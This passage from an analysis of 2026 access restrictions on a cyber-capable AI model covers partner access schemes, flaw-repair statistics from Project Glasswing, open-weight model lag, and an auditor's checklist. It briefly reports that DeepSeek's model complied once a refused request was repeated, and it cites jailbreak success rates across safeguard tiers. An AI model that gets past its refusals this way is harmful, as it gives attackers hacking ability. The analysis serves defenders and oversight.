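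Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted partners should help set the standards, so that countries could apply similar controls "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)).

In November, US Congresswoman Lori Trahan also objected to the order. She said Washington should not have withheld Mythos from its partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. She wanted them to have priority access to the best American models, according to HeadTopics' *US Lawmaker Lori Trahan Urges Priority AI Access for Australia*.

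### The talks on trusted partners

Three days after the order, G7 leaders met in Evian, France. Several delegations discussed wider access with US officials, mainly Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had signed the order. They considered a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats quoted in Republic World's *G7 Leaders Discuss ‘Trusted Partners’ Access to Cutting-Edge US AI Models*. The White House said only that it had an open line of communication with its allies.

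The talks don't seem to have produced a published scheme. The 26 June exemption covered only US companies and agencies. After the government lifted the order, Anthropic still had to coordinate with officials before giving Mythos to partners abroad. ENISA got access through its own negotiations.

The US has a trusted-partner programme for early access. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* reported in September that outsiders found the programme confusing, so an ally may not know how to qualify.

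### Pax Silica

The Trump administration launched the Pax Silica coalition in 2025 to secure supplies for AI, such as chips and critical minerals. The EU and several European governments joined in late June 2026, while the US was restricting their access to the best American models.

The National asked the State Department whether the restrictions contradicted the coalition's purpose. A representative replied that "ensuring American technology dominance and protecting critical technologies are not mutually exclusive", and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding" (The National). The US can lead in AI and protect it at the same time, but the reply does not address whether countries that help supply American AI would be able to use it, which is what the allies wanted to know.

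On 15 November, the US, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK signed the San Francisco Declaration, which commits them to protect sensitive AI technologies and infrastructure. They also agreed to set up working groups on topics such as AI adoption and security, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026).

The San Francisco Declaration warns against theft and illicit transfer that could give hostile actors a military or economic advantage (The National's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026)). Neither report mentions a promise of access to models. The partners could still benefit later, because a country that protects AI technology well has a better argument for receiving it.

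### Four ways to admit an ally

A government that wants to let allies use a restricted model has four main options, which it can combine.

| Option | What the ally gains | How exceptions build up |
|---|---|---|
| List of countries | Any suitable organisation there can apply | Each excluded country compares itself with one on the list |
| List of institutions | Named bodies can check their own systems | Their contractors and subsidiaries ask for access too |
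| National testing body | Early knowledge of what the model can do | More countries set up such bodies, and companies want access through them |
| Supervised hosting abroad | Sensitive data stays in the country | Neighbours ask to use the same data centre |

A list of approved countries is easy to announce but hard to keep short. The US might start with its four Five Eyes partners. Japan, France, Germany and Italy could then ask for the same treatment as the other G7 members, which would bring the list to eight. If the EU insisted on equal treatment for all 27 members, the list would grow to 32. Adding the remaining signatories of the San Francisco Declaration would bring it to 38. Each addition is easy to defend, but together they admit countries with very different security standards. A country list also does not specify who inside each country should have access.

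**A list of institutions** is more precise, because the US could admit the operator of a national power grid without admitting every company in the country. But institutions can have members or staff from many countries. NATO has 32 member states, so if the US listed NATO, it would have to decide whether to admit officers from all of them. The exemption of 26 June dealt with a similar problem by including the foreign employees of the listed American organisations.

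Limiting access to a national testing body keeps the number of users small. The body can warn its government about a model, but it can't check every bank's software. So in April, British officials were negotiating supervised early access for British firms, especially in finance, through UK AISI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). This would help the banks but make the testing laboratory more of an intermediary.

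This option also suits countries that already have the experts. The AI Security Institute has £66 million a year and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Ten other countries have set up similar organisations, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and any of them could ask for the same access.

**Supervised hosting** means running the model in an ally's territory while the developer keeps control of the weights. Local staff could send requests and store the logs, and the developer could still shut the model down remotely. This might have eased the EU's worry about Anthropic accessing its systems. But it would put the weights in another building, which makes theft more likely, and the host government could seize the machines in a dispute.

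Plans for American AI infrastructure abroad could allow host governments to have supervised copies of restricted models. The UAE and the US are planning a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, and Anthropic is considering Australia for data centres to train its models. Neither project is known to include such a copy. If one did, the cost of the data centre would be a reason to admit more users, since a single security agency couldn't use all the computing capacity.

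### Trading access for concessions

A government that controls access to a model can ask for something in return. Axios describes the Trump administration's approach to alliances as transactional. The US could offer a place on a country list in exchange for minerals, or allow hosting abroad in exchange for cheap energy and investment. It could also offer a testing body early access on condition that US agencies see its findings first.

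The EU seems to have anticipated a US demand for weaker rules in exchange for access. While its officials were preparing talks with the US on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, a Commission spokesperson said that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", according to Axios. This doesn't show that the US had offered such an exchange.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether access was given in exchange for something else. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips that AI companies need, so their places in Project Glasswing could look like a favour to important suppliers. Security could also explain their inclusion, since Anthropic said its first group of partners didn't represent the hardware industry well, and a flaw in a big hardware maker's products could affect many people.

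Trading access for other benefits can also weaken the security purpose of a restriction. A country with valuable minerals and poor security could get access before a safer country that has nothing to offer. Access may then be harder to withdraw, because the partner will feel that it gave something in return for it.

### China's controls on its own models

Governments other than the US also want a say in the release of advanced models. *AI's new gatekeepers* (Li, 2026) described both the US and China as tightening control over these models in July. China's controls are harder to assess. It requires companies to register AI services and pass a security assessment, but these rules mainly govern what companies offer the public in China, while the American order controlled who could use a model abroad.

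Whatever China was planning in July, it hadn't stopped its companies from publishing capable models by late August, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 without restricting downloads. If China later banned such releases, foreign users could keep the models they had but wouldn't get better ones. A government that relies on Chinese open-weight models therefore still depends on China to keep allowing new releases.

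### National and open-weight alternatives

Many governments are funding their own AI. Türkiye has announced a family of language models called Bilge, the UAE has Falcon, and Saudi Arabia has created a company, Humain, to build everything from data centres to applications. India and South Korea are supporting national models and buying computing power. TRT World's *No longer a fable, not a myth either*, an opinion article, calls such models "strategic insurance" but argues that computing power is still the main constraint.

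The British figures show how serious that constraint is. The UK government told the House of Lords in June that it was investing £1.6 billion (roughly $2 billion) in national AI capabilities, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. Anthropic reportedly pays one supplier of computing power $1.25 billion a month, so the whole British programme would cover less than two months of those payments. The money may still produce useful specialised models and chips, but probably not a replacement for Mythos.

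Open-weight models are a cheaper hedge, and they have been catching up with closed models. The AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched the cyber abilities of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A government that loses access to the newest American model could therefore fall back on an open-weight model whose cyber abilities are several months behind.

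Small models may be enough for some defensive work. Stanislav Fort, founder of the security company AISLE, showed that eight much smaller models could detect one of the flaws Anthropic had presented as a major discovery, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. But recognising one known flaw is easier than finding new ones across a whole operating system, so this doesn't make them equal to Mythos. A July document from the Council of the EU similarly says that existing models, including open ones, can already strengthen the EU's cyber defences, but that the most advanced capabilities come mainly from outside the EU.

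### Whether allies turn to Chinese models

RANE warned in June that American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. This is plausible because a buyer who might suddenly lose access to an American model has a reason to choose one it can download and keep, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese.

But the allies' behaviour in 2026 is mostly evidence against this. When Anthropic kept the EU waiting, the EU used OpenAI's models. Britain lobbied Washington to restore its testing access. The EU and Britain both joined an American coalition to protect AI technology, and several other governments funded their own models. There seems to be no public case of an allied government buying a Chinese model because of the June order.

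Purchases are an imperfect test because a ministry can download an open-weight model for free, without signing a contract. The order also lasted only 18 days, and most governments need far longer to choose a supplier. Researchers could get better evidence by comparing government tenders and software inventories from before June 2026 with those from a year or two later, and by checking whether the buyers had first tried to get an American model.

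The warning may be more accurate for countries that are not close US allies. Chatham House notes that some countries already prefer Chinese open models, while US allies compete for access to American ones. A government that never expects to become a trusted partner has less reason to wait for US permission.

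## Measuring what restrictions achieve and how long they last

Restrictions kept allied governments waiting, cost developers sales and blocked a lot of legitimate work. Whether that was worthwhile depends on what they achieved. A restriction on a model with hacking skills can succeed by reducing harmful use or by giving defenders time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same ability.

A restriction can keep criminals away from a model without getting flaws repaired, or the reverse. If a developer keeps every criminal out for six months but the defenders with access repair nothing, attackers will find all the same weaknesses when a rival publishes an equivalent model. If a few criminals get in through resellers while defenders repair most of the serious flaws, the restriction is still useful.

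### Why counting bans and blocks isn't enough

If a developer bans 1,000 accounts one month and 2,000 the next, the number of attackers may have doubled. The developer may instead have become better at finding them, or one reseller may have opened new accounts after every ban. The count doesn't show whether anyone carried out fewer attacks, and a banned attacker can switch to another model.

The number of blocked requests is even harder to interpret because most of them can be harmless. It also falls when a developer loosens a classifier, even if attackers make as many attempts as before.

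Case studies, such as those in the September 2026 misuse report listed on Anthropic's *Security* page, leave out the attackers a developer missed.

In a controlled test, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten hacking challenges, with five attempts at each, under the safeguards for different access tiers. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt for users without special access. In the lowest tier, Defense Access, they blocked 46 attempts, and the other four succeeded. In the Red Team tier, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. The safeguards therefore withheld much of the model's hacking ability from users without special access. The test can't measure how many real attackers gave up and how many used something else.

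### What Project Glasswing found and repaired

Project Glasswing is the best-documented attempt to give defenders a head start. By 22 May 2026, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic had also used Claude Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. The table shows what happened to the flaws that the model itself rated high or critical in those projects.

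| Stage, as of 22 May | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview reported them | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed they were real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed they were high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers | 530 |
| Maintainers had patched them | 75 |

The last two rows are measured slightly differently, because Anthropic reported some flaws before anyone had checked them and relied on the model's severity rating. Even so, maintainers had patched only about 14% of the serious flaws they knew about.

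Anthropic gave three reasons. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably fixed flaws without announcing it. Many were overloaded, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that average presumably leaves out flaws that haven't been patched yet.

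The first reason became weaker over the summer. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduced the dashboard's text. At that point the dashboard showed 1,596 disclosed flaws of all severities, 97 of them patched. The 90 days for all of these ended by 20 August. In early September, the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws. Unless Anthropic had missed some repairs, maintainers had therefore patched at most about a quarter of the May group.

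Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Anthropic's separate ledger of individual flaws. The table combines his figures with Anthropic's.

| Anthropic's open-source scanning | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, including unchecked ones | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Findings listed in the ledger | – | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Fixed, according to the ledger | – | 202 | 217 |
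| Fixed, according to the dashboard | 97 | 421 | – |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) calls the November figures a "staggering failure". The gap is large, but the 217 fixes are a poor measure of the whole project. Anthropic updates the ledger rarely and in batches, and its own dashboard showed twice as many fixes in September. The ledger also covers only open-source scanning, not what partners fixed in their own products. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) presents the 217 as the result of the whole project, but Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview.

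Partners' results look better in absolute terms. They reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and Anthropic's scanning added 5,500 by October. More than 33,000 of the total were of high or critical severity. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* adds that the data came from only 33 organisations and that over 9,300 patches had come out. If each patch fixed one flaw, the patches fixed about 7% of the total, or about 28% of the high and critical flaws if they all went to those.

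Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. Glasswing had about 200 members by June, six times the number that supplied data, so the estimate is reasonable if the others found nearly as many flaws on average. But organisations with impressive results may have been more likely to supply data.

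Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than the open-source work largely because the companies were repairing their own software. Because Opus 4.7 is on general sale, defenders would have made some repairs without Mythos, and an auditor shouldn't credit those to the restricted programme.

### Which figures outsiders have checked

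Outside security firms did most of the checking behind the May figures, and found that 90.6% of the reported flaws they examined were real. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview finds real flaws, although Anthropic published the result and the checked reports may not be typical. If the checkers started with the most convincing reports, Anthropic's projection of nearly 3,900 serious flaws among its existing findings would be too high.

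Maintainers rated flaws as less severe than Claude did. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that among flaws both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, an opt-in service that leaves more of the checking to maintainers. Its results for curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, were worse than those in the May sample. Of the 34 reports curl had published, its maintainers decided that 19 weren't vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. This suggests that leaving more of the checking to volunteers gives them a lot of extra work. It doesn't refute the 90.6%, because curl is only one project and the scanner's reports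 hadn't gone through the same checks as the May sample.

VulnCheck also questions how Anthropic's claimed accuracy could rise to 94.2% while the ledger accumulated over 1,600 duplicates. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because a duplicate can be a real flaw that someone else found first. But defenders learn nothing new from duplicates, so an auditor should subtract them.

Mozilla's repairs are easier to verify because Firefox's code is public. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes the increase to both more capable models and better techniques for directing them, so Mythos doesn't account for all of it.

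Some independent evidence also points to a wider effect. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a spike in publicly disclosed flaws after Mythos. This suggests that more flaws were found, but it doesn't show that more were fixed.

Nobody outside the programme seems to have checked the largest figure, the partners' 129,000 flaws. Responding to the May figures in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, security expert Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, since attackers could use them, but it could still let an auditor inspect a random sample in confidence.

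### How soon rivals caught up

UK AISI tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported in April that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. With only 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

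By mid-May, UK AISI had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish the simulation too. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* says the institute took this as a sign that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

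Sixteen days is far too short for most repairs. But GPT-5.5 is a closed model, so OpenAI could still block requests and ban attackers. Defenders completely lose their head start only when attackers can use an equivalent model without such controls, either because its safeguards fail or its weights are public.

The restricted model also kept improving. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, according to UK AISI's May result, quoted in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). An auditor therefore has to specify which version a rival has matched.

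### How researchers measure the lag of open-weight models

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, short cyber tasks, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
| UK AISI, simulated attacks, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months on average |
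| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates a lag of four to seven months. It matches an open-weight model with an earlier closed model that had similar results, then counts the months between their releases. For the short tasks, each model got five attempts at each of 70 problems, in areas such as finding flaws and breaking encryption. GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released in February, which puts the lag at the low end of the range. On The Last Ones, however, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a closed model released seven months earlier, which wasn't even the best closed model of its time.

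Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and calculated when the best closed model had last been at that level. If an open model scored 150 on 1 May and closed models had passed 150 on 1 January, the lag that day would be four months. Epoch then averaged the daily lags.

The average lag depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch's scores are uncertain, so it recalculates them many times from resampled benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag grew from four months to six.

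All these measurements describe the past. In June, UK AISI could tell that an open model had matched a closed model from February, but not how long an open model would take to match Mythos Preview. The institute says its results don't predict whether open models will repeat April's large jumps. *How far behind are open models?*, an online analysis, makes a similar distinction. It adds that the first model to pass a threshold may have had a lucky run, which makes the lag look longer than it is if researchers test more closed models than open ones.

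Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page suggests that open models took more than four months to catch up with Mythos on Epoch's cyber index, which gave defenders a head start of that length over anyone who relied on open weights. In October, the page listed GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model on the index, with a score that closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. GLM-5.3 was announced in August, so closed models reached that score in January or February, before Mythos Preview existed.

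Z.ai, the model's developer, reported a much smaller gap. It gave GLM-5.3 a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than the scores of both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Epoch's index is probably a better guide to the overall lag, because a developer can choose tests that favor its model. Epoch also warns that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. CAISI and UK AISI also found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

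The gap in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. UK AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber capabilities doubled every eight months, then shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A model five months behind has about 65% of the leader's ability at the first rate and about 48% at the second. Distillation can shorten the lag, though no one has measured by how much.

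### From a benchmark lag to real attacks

Attackers may not need to wait for an open model that matches the best closed one, because a model 6 to 7 months behind on an index can still be good enough for a dangerous task. In late October, Epoch reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each.

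Open models are also cheaper to run. UK AISI estimated that one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with a weaker model can afford many more attempts. The open models' safeguards rarely hindered the institute, and when DeepSeek's model refused, repeating the request was enough to make it comply.

Other differences make real harm arrive later than the benchmarks suggest. In UK AISI's simulated networks, the attacker starts with access, no staff watch for intruders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. A model that succeeds there could fail against a well-defended bank. Criminals also need time to adopt a new tool and find victims worth attacking.

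Defenders can use open models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The same article cites the counterargument that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

Evidence from actual attacks is still limited. VulnCheck tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two. It takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. That may be right, but a successful head start for defenders would also leave few flaws exploited, and investigators may not discover an attack until much later.

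### How much time defenders need

Suppose defenders know of 1,000 flaws and repair 15% of the remaining ones each month, and an equivalent open model arrives after five months. By then, 0.85^5, or 44%, of the flaws remain, so attackers find about 440 still unrepaired. If defenders repair 30% a month, 0.7^5, or 17%, remain. The table shows how the result changes if the open model arrives earlier or later.

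| Repaired each month | Left after 2 months | Left after 5 months | Left after 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 77% | 66% |
| 15% | 72% | 44% | 27% |
| 30% | 49% | 17% | 6% |

If defenders patch 15% of the remaining flaws each month, 72% are still unpatched when a rival releases its model after two months instead of five. If patching is slow, even a long head start achieves little. At 5% a month, two-thirds of the flaws are still unpatched after eight months.

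If defenders repair 15% of the remaining flaws each month, they would need ten months to reduce the unrepaired share to 20%. At 30% a month, they would get slightly below 20% in five months. A developer that can't extend its head start may therefore get just as much benefit by paying maintainers to make repairs faster. A very short delay helps much less. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, and at 15% a month, defenders would repair only about 7% of the remaining flaws in that time.

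The example is optimistic because it ignores installation delays and new flaws. A repair doesn't protect anyone who hasn't installed it. If installation takes a month, only the first four months of repairs count, and the share of flaws still open after five months rises from 44% to 52% at the slower rate (15%) and from 17% to 24% at the faster one. If programmers also add 50 new flaws a month to the original 1,000, about 630 are open after five months at the slower rate, even without installation delays.

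It also treats all flaws alike. An attacker may need only one, so repairing the 100 most dangerous flaws could do more good than repairing 500 minor ones.

### A checklist for an auditor

An auditor should agree on the measurements with the developer or government before a restriction starts, because a starting point is hard to reconstruct later. The first table lists what to request.

| Request | What it shows | What can mislead |
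|---|---|---|
| Dates on which someone found, confirmed, reported and fixed each flaw | How much of the head start defenders used, and where they got stuck | Duplicates, withdrawn reports and totals that don't match |
| A random sample of flaws for an outsider to retest | How many are real and serious | A sample the developer picked |
| The share of users who have installed each fix | How many people the repair protects | An average that hides hospitals with old software |
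| Success rates on harmful tasks at each access tier, including with known jailbreaks | How much ability the safeguards withhold | Tests of an older or different model |
| The same private tests on the newest rival and open-weight models | Whether the restriction still withholds anything | Public benchmarks that developers have trained on |
| For each known misuse case, the time until the ban and the harm done by then | How well monitoring limits damage | Cases nobody detected |
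| The price and reliability of resold access | How hard it is for excluded users to get in | Resellers that substitute another model |
| Numbers of rejected and waiting defenders, and of legitimate tasks blocked | What the restriction costs | Defenders who never applied |

The second table shows how an auditor might respond to the results.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Approved users complete attacks before anyone stops them, and open models can't yet do the same | Tighten admission and monitoring |
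| A jailbreak gives ordinary customers abilities meant for the top tier | Tighten the safeguards, and withdraw the affected function if that takes long |
| Safeguards block work that open models do equally well | Loosen those safeguards |
| Approved defenders repair flaws as fast as they find them, and qualified applicants are waiting | Loosen admission |
| Maintainers have a growing backlog of confirmed flaws | Leave access as it is and pay for repairs |
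| An open model matches the restricted one in private tests and practical trials | End the restriction, unless the developer can show what it still prevents |

These signs can conflict. For example, an open model may match the restricted one while maintainers still have thousands of flaws to repair. The backlog is then a reason to help the maintainers, but not to keep the restriction, because attackers can already get the same capabilities from the open model.
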